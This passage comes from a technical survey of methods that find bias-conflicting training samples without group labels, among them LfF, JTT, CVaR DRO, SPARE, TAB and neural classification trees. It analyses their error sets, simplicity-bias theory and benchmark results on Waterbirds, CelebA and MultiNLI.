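If 5% of the samples are like the hard one and the rest are like the easy one, the hard samples' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 24%. The gap between the two weights widens as $f_B$ grows overconfident. Once $f_D$ gives the correct label 0.95 on both samples, the easy sample's weight is 0.50 and the hard sample's is 0.98 if $f_B$ has stayed at the probabilities in the table. If $f_B$ has reached the 99.995% that GCE leads to, the weights are 0.001 and 0.995. Late in training, an easy sample's weight therefore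 depends on the ratio of two tiny losses and can fluctuate, so Nam and colleagues steady it with a moving average of each loss. LfF produces weights rather than a list of suspected samples, so anyone who wants to inspect those samples has to choose a cutoff.

The exaggeration was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained $f_B$ with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on the unbiased test images was 49.9%, no better than ERM's 50.3%, whereas the full method reached 74.0%. The ordinary network had learned some of the digits' shapes as well as color, so it got about half of the bias-conflicting images right, which made it too accurate to be a good detector of them.

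In these controlled tests, LfF often beat group DRO (74.0% against 71.3% in the same setting) on accuracy averaged over all combinations of digit and color, which group DRO does not optimize. LfF did less well on worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues ran it on their four datasets and tuned it on group-labeled validation data, it closed 72% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on CelebA, but only 29% on Waterbirds, 23% on MultiNLI and 11% on CivilComments. The best $q$ on CivilComments was 0.00001, which makes GCE practically the same as cross-entropy, so exaggeration did not help there.

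One of LfF's successes also shows that upweighted samples need not be bias-conflicting. Nam and colleagues built a dataset of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, in which the training images show each action in its typical place and the test images show it elsewhere. LfF raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. But the training set was designed to have almost no images of climbers away from rock walls, so the gain must have come mostly from upweighting typical images that were hard for some other reason.

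### Just Train Twice: stop early and list the errors

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, drops the special loss and the second simultaneous network. It has two settings of its own, the number of epochs $T$ and the upweighting factor $\lambda$:

1. Train a reference model by ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training samples that it misclassifies in the *error set* $E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f(x_i) \neq y_i\}$.
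3. Train a new model by ERM on a dataset that contains each sample in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other sample once.

The third step minimizes $\lambda \sum_{E} \ell + \sum_{\text{not } E} \ell$. With $\lambda = 1$ it is just ERM.

Training for too long empties the error set, but a model that stops too soon makes mistakes that have little to do with the background. On Waterbirds, the final model did well when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse on either side. The useful range depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Liu and colleagues chose 60 epochs for the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, but only one for CelebA and two for each of the text datasets. They set $\lambda$ to 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 6 for the text datasets. On the image datasets, they also limited the reference model with a very low learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights, so copying $T$ alone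 will not reproduce the error set.

Liu and colleagues checked the error sets against the true group labels. The table gives recall and precision for the worst group only, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Training data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% |
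| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic, mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |

### Inside the Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues also published each group's *enrichment*, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Together with the recall and precision, the enrichments can be used to calculate how many images from each group are in the Waterbirds error set. A recall of 87.5% means the set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The precision is 19.1%, so those 49 images are 19.1% of the set, which has about 257 images in total. The enrichments of the other groups (6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land) then give their counts to within about one image.

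| Group | Training images | Flagged | Share of group flagged | Share of error set | Share of second training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 37% | 26% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 88% | 19% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 53% | 48% |

More than half of the images JTT flags are bias-aligned waterbirds on water. The flagged set contains 117 of the 240 bias-conflicting images, which gives a detection recall of 49% and a precision of 46% across both conflicting groups. That is much better than chance, but recall differs greatly between the two groups. JTT flags 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but misses most of the landbirds on water.

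The last column gives the number of times each group appears in the second training run with $\lambda = 100$. In the original data, waterbirds appear in only 1.6% of the images with a land background and 85% of those with a water background. In the second run, the figures are 56% and 68%, so a classifier that saw only the background could do no better than answer "waterbird" every time. If the 136 waterbirds on water had not been flagged, the same $\lambda$ would have reversed the correlation, with landbirds in 87% of the images with a water background. This may be part of the reason why removing these false alarms from the flagged set lowered the final model's worst-group accuracy by six points.

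### Why rare classes fill the error set

Liu and colleagues suspect that waterbirds on water appear among the flagged samples because waterbirds are rare, and the group counts support this explanation. Water is weaker evidence for "waterbird" than land is for "landbird", so an indistinct lake or an unusual-looking bird can more easily cause a model that relies on the background to make a mistake. The reference model misclassified 17% of all waterbirds and 2% of all landbirds.

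The effect is larger on CelebA, where 15% of the people are blond. The published figures imply an error set of about 14,000 images, of which about three quarters are blond women and 9.4% are blond men. Flagging every blond person, without a model, would find all the blond men at a precision of 5.7%. The trained detector improves on this modestly, raising precision to 9.4% but missing 5% of the blond men.

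On CivilComments, the error set is nearly a list of the toxic comments. Groups of toxic comments have enrichments of about 8.5 whichever identity they mention, and non-toxic groups have enrichments below 0.1. This implies that the reference model misclassified about 96% of the toxic comments and at most 1% of the non-toxic ones, so it predicted "non-toxic" almost every time. It had learned which label was common and hardly anything about identities. On MultiNLI, the model does treat negation as a sign of contradiction, since it misclassifies about two thirds of the neutral pairs with negation and only 6% of the contradictions with negation. But it also misclassifies nearly a third of the whole training set, so the errors that negation explains are mixed in with pairs that are simply difficult.

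A formula in Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, shows how quickly such dilution sets in. Let $\rho$ be the share of bias-aligned samples, and suppose that the reference model's prediction departs from the spurious attribute with probability $\epsilon$, in all groups alike. The model then misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the bias-aligned samples and $1 - \epsilon$ of the bias-conflicting ones, so the precision of the error set is

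$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, as Garg and colleagues assume for Waterbirds, the precision is 72%. It falls to 50% at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and to 32% at $\epsilon = 0.10$. Precision also falls when bias-conflicting samples are rarer. If they make up 0.5% of the data, it is 20% at $\epsilon = 0.02$. The assumption that $\epsilon$ is the same in every group is optimistic when classes are unequal. On Waterbirds, the predictions of JTT's model disagreed with the background for 0.1% of landbirds on land, 13% of waterbirds on water and 63% of landbirds on water.

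It is therefore worth comparing the error set with the class counts before interpreting it. If nearly all of the flagged samples have the rare label, and the model misclassifies nearly all samples with that label, it has only detected the rare class. Comparing samples only with others of the same class, or training the reference model on balanced classes, should give a cleaner list for a person to review. It is less clear that this would also improve the final model, because the waterbirds on water seem to help.

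### Why a moving target did worse

A method that never fixes its list at all is older than JTT. *CVaR DRO* minimizes the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training samples with the highest loss:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta, \alpha) = \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

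No sample may have a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$, so the weighted loss is largest when the $\alpha n$ samples with the highest loss get that weight and the others get zero. Training recomputes this selection at every step from the current model's losses.

Lowering the average of the $\alpha n$ highest losses protects any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, because the group's average loss can't exceed that average. This guarantee doesn't require group labels, but it covers the waterbirds on land only if $\alpha$ is 1.2% or less. Liu and colleagues tried values from 10% up on Waterbirds and got the best validation result at 20%, where the guarantee covers only the two bias-aligned groups.

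CVaR DRO closed 18% of the gap to group DRO on Waterbirds, 41% on CelebA, 1% on MultiNLI and 25% on CivilComments, and JTT did better on all four. To see why, Liu and colleagues tracked which samples had the highest losses during training. On Waterbirds, the selection alternated between the worst group and the others, and at times included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. (They also report that these images made up as much as 10% of the selection. That seems inconsistent with $\alpha = 20\%$, which selects 959 images, because all 56 waterbirds on land would be only 5.8% of them.) On CelebA, they set $\alpha$ to the exact share of blond men. The selection had a slightly higher share of blond men than JTT's error set, but it held only 1,387 images and so included just 13% of the blond men.

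They then changed JTT to behave more like CVaR DRO. After the usual first stage, with $T = 50$, they replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the final model's current mistakes, and retuned the other settings for each $K$.

| | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ | $K = 30$ | $K = 50$ | Never updated (standard JTT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.3% |

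Frequent updates clearly hurt, but replacing the set every 50 epochs gave a slightly better result than never replacing it, so the table does not show that all updates hurt. The table covers only one dataset and has no error bars, and $K = 10$ beat $K = 20$, so differences of a few points mean little.

Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause. A likely one is that the final model identifies bias-conflicting samples poorly because it is learning to classify them. Once it classifies the waterbirds on land correctly, they drop out of the error set and other mistakes replace them, so training no longer pushes the model to ignore the background. LfF also updates its sample weights continually, but those weights depend partly on a separate network that keeps misclassifying the same samples.

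### The same idea in language tasks

Researchers working on text began using limited models at about the same time. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) limits the data, training a copy of the main model, BERT, for several epochs on a small random subset (2,000 sentence pairs for MultiNLI). The copy is then applied to the remaining training samples. The probability it gives the correct label, $p_b$, measures how easily superficial features explain a sample, and each sample gets a weight of $1 - p_b$ when the main model is trained. Several passes over a tiny subset worked better than one pass over a larger one. After the single pass, the copy gave its chosen label, out of three, a probability of only about 0.4, which was too low to separate the samples.

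In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues limited the model's size instead. Their weak model had 4 million parameters, compared with the main model's 110 million, and trained on all the data. They sorted 1,000 of its most confident mistakes on MultiNLI by hand. In 43%, the model had answered "contradiction" and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the two sentences shared many words. About 86% therefore fitted one of two known biases. This suggests that confident mistakes reflect bias much more often than the full set of mistakes, which on MultiNLI is mostly noise.

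Sanh and colleagues use these mistakes in a *product of experts*, which adds the frozen weak model's outputs to the main model's during training and discards them afterwards. The main model learns little from samples the weak model gets confidently right, because the sum already fits the label, but it has to outweigh the weak model on samples that model gets confidently wrong. They tested the main model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, where the first sentence entails the second in only half the pairs. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the pairs without entailment, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs with entailment and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary MultiNLI data. Utama and colleagues found a similar trade-off, with gains on HANS about as large as those of methods designed specifically to counter word overlap (7.0 points against 6.4 with a product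 of experts).

Both methods need some bias-conflicting samples to learn from. Sanh and colleagues planted an artificial clue to the label in 20,000 training pairs and varied how often the clue was right. As its accuracy approached 100%, hardly any informative mistakes remained, and the robust model's accuracy collapsed too. Later work still relies on a limited model's predictions. *IBADR* (2023), for instance, scores samples by a shallow model's confidence and then generates new training samples with low scores.

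### Sorting mistakes into a tree

Garg and colleagues turn the same signal into part of the classifier. Their *neural classification tree* (NCT) starts with one node for each class and trains for only one to three epochs. Each node then splits in two, with an easy child for the samples that the network classified correctly and a hard child for the rest. If $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the number of sample $i$'s node in round $t$, and $d_i^{(t)}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, then

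$$\ell_i^{(t+1)} = 2\,\ell_i^{(t)} + d_i^{(t)}.$$

In the next round, the network learns to predict the new node, which implies the class. For Waterbirds, the four outputs are easy landbird, hard landbird, easy waterbird and hard waterbird. The hard outputs have an extra layer because their samples are assumed to need richer features. The process runs for at most three rounds, so the groups change no more than twice, and each split refines the previous groups. The network assigns a new image to the node with the highest output, which shows both the predicted class and whether the image resembles the samples that were hard in training.

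Garg and colleagues chose the settings and the depth without group labels, by the lowest validation accuracy among the tree's own groups. These are the worst-group accuracies they report:

| Dataset | ERM | NCT | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 93% |
| Colored MNIST, five classes | 0.0% | 72.9% | 78.5% | 93% |
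| Undersampled MNIST | 93.9% | 93.7% | 96.8% | none |

The figures for ERM and group DRO come from earlier publications, some with weak baselines. NCT closes 82% of the gap when measured against Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds results, which is still strong for a method without group labels.

The task in Undersampled MNIST is to tell whether a digit is below 5, and the training data contain very few eights. ERM already gets most of the eights right, so its mistakes contain little information about them and the tree does not improve the results. The fifth benchmark, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which colored patches appear mainly next to benign lesions, is also inconclusive, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.959 for NCT and 0.957 for ERM. Benign lesions without a patch make up 57% of the benign lesions in the training data, and fewer than half of them reach the hard node, although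 Garg and colleagues present them as a minority that the tree isolates.

The groups are clearer on Waterbirds. At test time, 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land reach the hard node of their class, while about 90% of each bias-aligned group reaches the easy one. These rates describe how the finished tree sorts new images, so they are not comparable with the recall of JTT's error set, which is measured on training images. The separation would also look worse on data with the training set's proportions, where landbirds on land outnumber landbirds on water 19 to 1. About 8% of landbirds on land miss their easy node, and if all of those went to the hard landbird node, only 36% of the images there would be bias-conflicting. Garg and colleagues warn that under severe class imbalance, a small misrouting rate can let samples from an oversized easy group outnumber the true minority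 in a hard node.

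## Separate the groups by how early they are learned

A list of the reference model's mistakes omits every bias-conflicting sample that the model classifies correctly. JTT's list, for example, omitted the 63% of landbirds on water that its model classified correctly. The model may still have been less confident about them than about landbirds on land, or have taken longer to learn them. SPARE and TAB, two methods from 2024, look for such differences among samples with the same label.

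Both depend on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple patterns before complex ones. The effect is easy to see in Waterbirds because researchers can separate each bird from its background. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) tracked a ResNet-50's outputs for landbirds on land and found that its outputs for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone.

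### The first steps of training

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) derive how fast a network learns each feature. They write each input as $x_i = v_c + v_s + \xi_i$, where $v_c$ is the core feature of class $c$, $v_s$ is a spurious feature and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The classes are $+1$ and $-1$. During the first steps of training, the two features contribute

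$$f_t(v_c) = c\,A_t\left(\frac{n_c}{n} \pm \epsilon\right)\|v_c\|^2, \qquad f_t(v_s) = c\,A_t\left(\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n} \pm \epsilon\right)\|v_s\|^2$$

to the network's output. The shared factor is $A_t = 2\eta\zeta^2 t/d$, where $t$ is the number of steps, $\eta$ the learning rate, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $\zeta$ a constant that depends on the activation function. Class $c$ has $n_c$ of the $n$ samples, and $n_{c,s}$ of those have the spurious feature. The other class, $c'$, has $n_{c',s}$ samples with the same spurious feature. The error $\epsilon$ shrinks as $d$ grows.

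Both contributions grow in proportion to $t$, so the larger one comes from the feature with the larger product of squared strength and count. The core feature always has the larger count, because every sample in the class has it and no sample in the other class does. A spurious feature can therefore contribute more only if it is stronger. On Waterbirds, the count is 3,682 for the landbird feature and 3,442 for a land background (3,498 landbirds minus 56 waterbirds), so the background contributes more once its squared strength exceeds 3,682/3,442 ≈ 1.07 times the bird's. For waterbirds on a water background, the threshold is 1,113/(1,057 − 184) ≈ 1.27. These numbers are only an illustration, since no single vector describes all landbirds or all forests.

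Fazla and Hashemi derive a similar condition from a different approximation of neural networks. If $\alpha$ is the share of bias-aligned samples and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the two features, the spurious feature is learned faster when $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$. For Waterbirds, this requires $\beta^s/\beta^c$ to exceed about 1.11. When this condition holds, the expected loss for some time after training starts is below $\log 2$ (the loss of a 50:50 guess) for bias-aligned samples and above it for bias-conflicting ones.

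### Why groups can separate before any mistakes appear

The spurious feature does not have to lead for the groups to separate. All samples in a class share the same core feature in this model, so its contribution cancels when one compares them with each other. Suppose that every majority group has at least $K$ samples and every minority group at most $k$. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues prove that, for nearly all samples in class $+1$,

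$$f_t(x_i) \ge \rho_t + A_t\left(\frac{K-k}{n}\,\|v_s\|^2 + \delta_i \pm \epsilon\right) \quad \text{in the majority group,}$$

$$f_t(x_i) \le \rho_t + A_t\left(-\frac{K-k}{n}\,\|v_s\|^2 + \delta_i \pm \epsilon\right) \quad \text{in the minority group,}$$

if the minority's spurious feature is the one that the other class usually has. The term $\rho_t$ is the same for the whole class and includes the core feature's contribution. The term $\delta_i$ is the effect of noise, which has to be small compared with the gap between the groups.

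The table applies the two contribution formulas to Waterbirds with birds and backgrounds of equal strength, omitting the factors shared by all four groups. Positive outputs mean "landbird".

| Group | From the bird | From the background | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | +0.768 | +0.718 | +1.486 | right |
| Landbird on water | +0.768 | −0.182 | +0.586 | right |
| Waterbird on land | −0.232 | +0.718 | +0.486 | wrong |
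| Waterbird on water | −0.232 | −0.182 | −0.414 | right |

Within each class, the outputs for the two backgrounds differ by 0.900, so clustering could find both bias-conflicting groups, whereas a list of mistakes would contain only the waterbirds on land. The network misclassifies waterbirds on land when the background's squared strength is about a third of the bird's, but it would misclassify landbirds on water only if the background's were more than 4.2 times the bird's. This fits JTT's error set, which contained a far larger share of the waterbirds on land than of the landbirds on water. The calculation leaves out a term for class imbalance, which pushes every output towards "landbird" and so makes the difference between the two bias-conflicting groups larger.

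### When the network ignores the core feature

The second result concerns a slightly later point, $T$, when the network has gone as far as a linear model can and starts to learn more complex functions. Let $R = \sigma/\|v\|$ be a feature's *noise-to-signal ratio*, the spread of the noise along that feature divided by its strength. For samples in a majority group, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues bound the core feature's contribution by

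$$|f_T(v_c)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c} + \text{terms that vanish for large } n \text{ and } d.$$

Either feature alone is enough to fit the labels of the majority groups, but noise in a feature passes into the output and raises the loss. The solution with the lowest loss therefore relies on the less noisy feature, even if the other predicts the label more reliably. If $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, the core feature contributes at most 0.14 to an output that should be $+1$ or $-1$. If $R_s$ is half of $R_c$, the bound is 0.71, which hardly restricts the core feature.

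Once the spurious feature has reduced the majority's loss to almost zero, those samples contribute little gradient for learning the core feature. The network can memorize the few remaining samples, which gives a low training error but doesn't improve accuracy on new samples from the same groups.

The proofs assume a wide two-layer network that starts from random weights and trains on the squared error. They also assume that the features are orthogonal (none overlaps with another) and that the network behaves almost like a linear model early in training. The noise-to-signal result further requires balanced classes and very small minority groups. The number of training samples must also exceed the number of input dimensions. Colored MNIST meets that condition, with 50,000 images of 2,352 values each, but Waterbirds has only 4,795 images of 150,528 values. The theory therefore makes early separation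 on Waterbirds plausible but does not guarantee it. The direct evidence comes from Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, who found that early in training a network's output changed little when they replaced a Waterbirds image with its background alone, but changed a lot when they kept only the bird.

### SPARE: cluster the early outputs

SPARE, short for "separate early and resample", turns this analysis into four steps:

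1. Train a network by ERM for a few epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the samples by the network's outputs. Choose the number of clusters by the *silhouette score*, which is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ for a sample at an average distance $a$ from its own cluster and $b$ from the nearest other one. An average near 1 means compact, well-separated clusters.
3. Give each sample the weight $w_i = 1/|V_{c,j}|$, where $|V_{c,j}|$ is the size of its cluster, and the sampling probability $p_i = w_i^\lambda / \sum_i w_i^\lambda$.
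4. Train without the bias by drawing mini-batches with these probabilities.

With $\lambda = 1$, the clusters in a class supply equal numbers of samples. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used 1 when a class had a silhouette score of at least 0.9, and 2 or 3 otherwise. They describe this as needing no further tuning, but the rule does not determine whether to use 2 or 3. They used $\lambda = 3$ on Waterbirds, where the score was 0.758, and $\lambda = 2$ on CelebA, where it was 0.757. The choice matters because a cluster's total share is proportional to $|V_{c,j}|^{1-\lambda}$. If the clusters on Waterbirds matched the true groups exactly, $\lambda = 3$ would draw 99.7% of each class from its bias-conflicting samples and reverse the correlation. This setting presumably works because the smaller clusters contain more samples than the true minority groups and are less pure.

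The clustering adds little time. It took 0.07 seconds on Waterbirds and 32 seconds on CelebA. A full SPARE run on Waterbirds took 76 minutes, compared with 72 minutes for ERM and about nine hours for JTT. SPARE's worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, slightly above group DRO's 89.9% and 88.9% in the same comparison. However, SPARE used validation group labels to choose the epoch for clustering.

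On CelebA, the groups that JTT and EIIL inferred followed hair color more closely than gender, while SPARE's followed gender. Clustering each class separately probably helps, because it prevents the rare label from determining the split. Clustering the final outputs worked best on the other benchmarks, but on CelebA, clustering the features from the layer before gave better results.

### Green leaves and insects

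Restricted ImageNet is a more realistic test because it had no known spurious attribute and no group labels. It combines many ImageNet categories into nine classes, such as dogs, frogs and insects. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it from random weights and inspected SPARE's clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. They looked for clusters with many misclassified images and found frogs that the network had classified as insects.

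At epoch 8, SPARE split the insects into 18,974 images that the network classified almost perfectly and 7,026 that it got right only 36% of the time. The first cluster contained many insects on green leaves. Heat maps of the image regions behind the predictions showed that the network was using the leaves and still did so at the end of training.

The researchers then labeled the insect and frog backgrounds by hand to compare methods. GEORGE, one of these methods, clusters the internal features of a fully trained model. "Minority" below means the bias-conflicting images of a class.

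| Method | Minority recall | Insect minority accuracy | Frog minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 91.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| EIIL | 78.8% | 88.3% | 69.2% | 93.1% |
| JTT | 82.6% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 89.4% | 80.8% | 94.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

SPARE had the highest recall and was the only one of the four detection methods to improve both minorities. However, the comparison favors SPARE because it measures recall on a correlation that SPARE found. A correlation that only EIIL or JTT could detect would not appear in the table. High recall is also easier to achieve with a large cluster, and the comparison does not include precision.

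SPARE's gain over ERM on frogs may be only three images. The frog accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct images out of 26 (21, 24 and 18), so the test set may have only 26 such frogs.

SPARE also assumes that the smaller cluster contains the bias-conflicting samples, so it gives that cluster more weight. That assumption held for the insects, but the frogs split into 1,578 images that the network had learned and 2,322 that it mostly got wrong. SPARE therefore gave more weight to the frogs that the network already classified correctly. The same happened with cats, turtles and crabs. Checking which cluster the network learned first is safer than relying on size.

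### TAB: cluster the whole loss history

SPARE depends on choosing a good moment to look. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found that the share of bias-conflicting samples a model misclassifies falls quickly during training, and at different rates on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their method, TAB (targeted augmentations for bias mitigation), therefore uses the whole of training:

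1. Train a helper model by ERM until it fits the training data, and record every sample's loss at every epoch. A sample's *loss history* is the list $h_i = (\ell_{i,1}, \dots, \ell_{i,T})$ of its losses over $T$ epochs.
2. Within each class, split the loss histories into two clusters with k-means.
3. Repeat randomly chosen samples from the smaller cluster until both clusters are the same size.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

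If a model learns one sample in the second epoch and another in the fortieth, both can end with a loss near zero, but their loss histories will be very different. TAB's helper model can therefore train for longer than JTT's without losing this difference. TAB also needs no settings beyond those of ordinary training, because it always uses two clusters and uses their sizes to determine how often samples repeat.

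Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared TAB with other methods when no group labels were available, even for validation. Every method except group DRO had to choose its settings by average validation accuracy. The first three columns give worst-group accuracy, and the last gives TAB's recall.

| Dataset | ERM | TAB | Group DRO | Bias-conflicting samples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 55.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
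| CelebA (15% of the data) | 34.8% | 40.0% | 85.7% | 41% |
| Colored MNIST, ten digits | 47.0% | 63.3% | 59.3% | 29% |
| Colored MNIST, odd or even | 56.0% | 81.9% | 57.7% | 66% |

TAB closed 47% of the gap on Waterbirds but only 10% on CelebA. It beat group DRO on the two digit datasets, but group DRO is a weak comparison there because the smallest groups are tiny (about 0.01% of the training images in the ten-digit version). JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 44.5% under these conditions, no better than ERM's, so much of TAB's advantage comes from having nothing to tune.

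TAB misses more than half of the bias-conflicting samples on three of the four datasets. On Waterbirds it finds 41% of them, compared with 49% in JTT's published error set, although JTT needed group annotations on the validation data to choose when to stop training. The paper reports that bias-conflicting samples make up 66% of the rebalanced Waterbirds data, but the true share can hardly exceed 52%, because half of each rebalanced class comes from the larger cluster, which is nearly all bias-aligned. A figure of 66% would be possible if it described only the smaller clusters, in which case it would be close to TAB's precision.

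Using TAB on data that may have no bias lowers accuracy moderately. On a bird dataset with 200 species and no known spurious attribute, average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 73.0% with TAB, compared with 69.9% for JTT. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 300 epochs on Waterbirds produce only 1.4 million numbers.

### Exaggerating the bias before clustering

Fazla and Hashemi combine loss histories with LfF's idea of exaggerating the reference model's bias. After each epoch, they give every sample the weight

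$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\mathrm{median}_j\,\ell_j}\right),$$

so a sample with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37 and one with four times that loss gets 0.02. The model trains mainly on what it already finds easy. They then split the loss histories into two clusters, in which samples with a high average loss count for more.

They also explain why one difficulty score per sample isn't enough. A high loss can come from a misleading background or an unusual bird, and early in training the background affects the loss more. When they trained on the 10% of samples with the highest EL2N score, a common measure of early prediction error, worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on a version of UrbanCars. Ordinary training on all of that UrbanCars data, with balanced classes, gave 66.0%. They therefore train a second network on top of the frozen biased model to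 score the core feature separately. The biased model's predictions already account for the spurious attribute.

The final selection combines the high-loss cluster with bias-aligned samples chosen by this second score. Training on that 10% of the data gave 91.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on the UrbanCars version, compared with 90.0% and 74.5% for training on all the data with the true groups balanced. These results depend on both the clustering and the second score, so they do not show how accurate the clusters are.

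### When the order of learning is no guide

The methods above work best if the network learns the spurious attribute clearly before the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, show that this need not happen. Their inputs are strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, with the core and spurious features computed from different positions. In one version, both features are *staircase functions*, which depend on whether

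$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_k$$

is negative. The first terms are easy to learn and make the later ones easier. A network can therefore learn the simple part of the core feature at the same time as the spurious one, even when the core feature has twice as many terms. Qiu and colleagues argue that real tasks resemble staircases, and they report a counterexample in which methods that rely on early learning of the spurious feature fail completely.

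Partial learning of the core feature would also be a problem for clustering. SPARE's theory assumes that the core feature is identical throughout a class. If some birds have an obvious webbed foot and others do not, the model's outputs will differ for that reason as well, and the clusters may separate easy birds from hard ones instead of separating birds on matching backgrounds from birds on conflicting ones.

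Early separation would also fail for a spurious attribute that is harder to learn than the core feature, but such an attribute may do less damage. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes, as Nam and colleagues had, that only attributes easier to learn than the core feature hurt generalization. When the two are about equally hard, the attribute can be harmful without standing out early. Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one still slowed the learning of the core feature considerably.

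The amount of data can also change the order. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026), a network adopts a more complex feature only when it improves predictions enough to outweigh the extra complexity. More data makes this more likely. This can move a network from a simple shortcut to the core feature, but it can also lead the network to learn a complex, unreliable cue that it would have ignored with less data. Early clusters would probably not reveal such a cue, because the network learns it late.

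The optimizer also affects how early each group is learned. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimizer that learns different features at more similar rates. The models classified handwritten digits, with an extra pixel as the spurious feature. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned the digit first and was more robust than Muon. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned mainly the pixel, while Muon learned both features at once and did better. Training the reference model with SGD may therefore separate the groups more clearly, even if the final model is trained with Muon.

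Pretraining appears to let the groups be separated earlier. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues separated them after one or two epochs with networks pretrained on ImageNet, but used epoch 8 for the network trained from random weights. The proofs do not cover pretrained networks, and one that already represents the core feature well could learn to use it as early as the spurious one. Features from larger models can also reflect spurious features. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, represents as similar mainly because of their backgrounds. These selected examples do not establish the order in which a fine-tuned model would learn the two features.

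With a pretrained model, it makes sense to record outputs several times within the first epoch, especially on a large dataset. At SPARE's batch size, two epochs on Waterbirds take about 75 training steps, while one epoch on CelebA takes about 1,270.

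## Read the signal from held-out mistakes or a fully trained model

A large network trained for long enough reaches near-zero loss on every training sample, so its mistakes and final losses no longer separate the groups. Sagawa and colleagues' network fit all 56 waterbirds on land in training but got only 60% of new ones right, presumably because it had memorized many of the 56. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that spurious correlations are particularly harmful when combined with memorization. Once a network has memorized the exceptions, it has no loss left to reduce by learning a more reliable feature.

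JTT and SPARE inspect the network before the training loss stops separating the groups, so someone has to choose when to inspect it. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) report that on Waterbirds, groups inferred from training errors led to 79% worst-group accuracy with exactly the right stopping point and 68% without it. Predictions on held-out samples, the network's internal features and its response to altered inputs can still separate the groups after the training loss no longer does.

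### XRM: train on one half, predict the other

A network cannot memorize an image that it never trains on. If it misclassifies a withheld waterbird on land, the rule it learned from the other images does not cover that bird. XRM, short for cross-risk minimization, gets such a prediction for every training sample:

1. Assign each training sample at random to one of two halves, and train a classifier on each half. The two classifiers are called twins. Their loss gives every class the same total weight.
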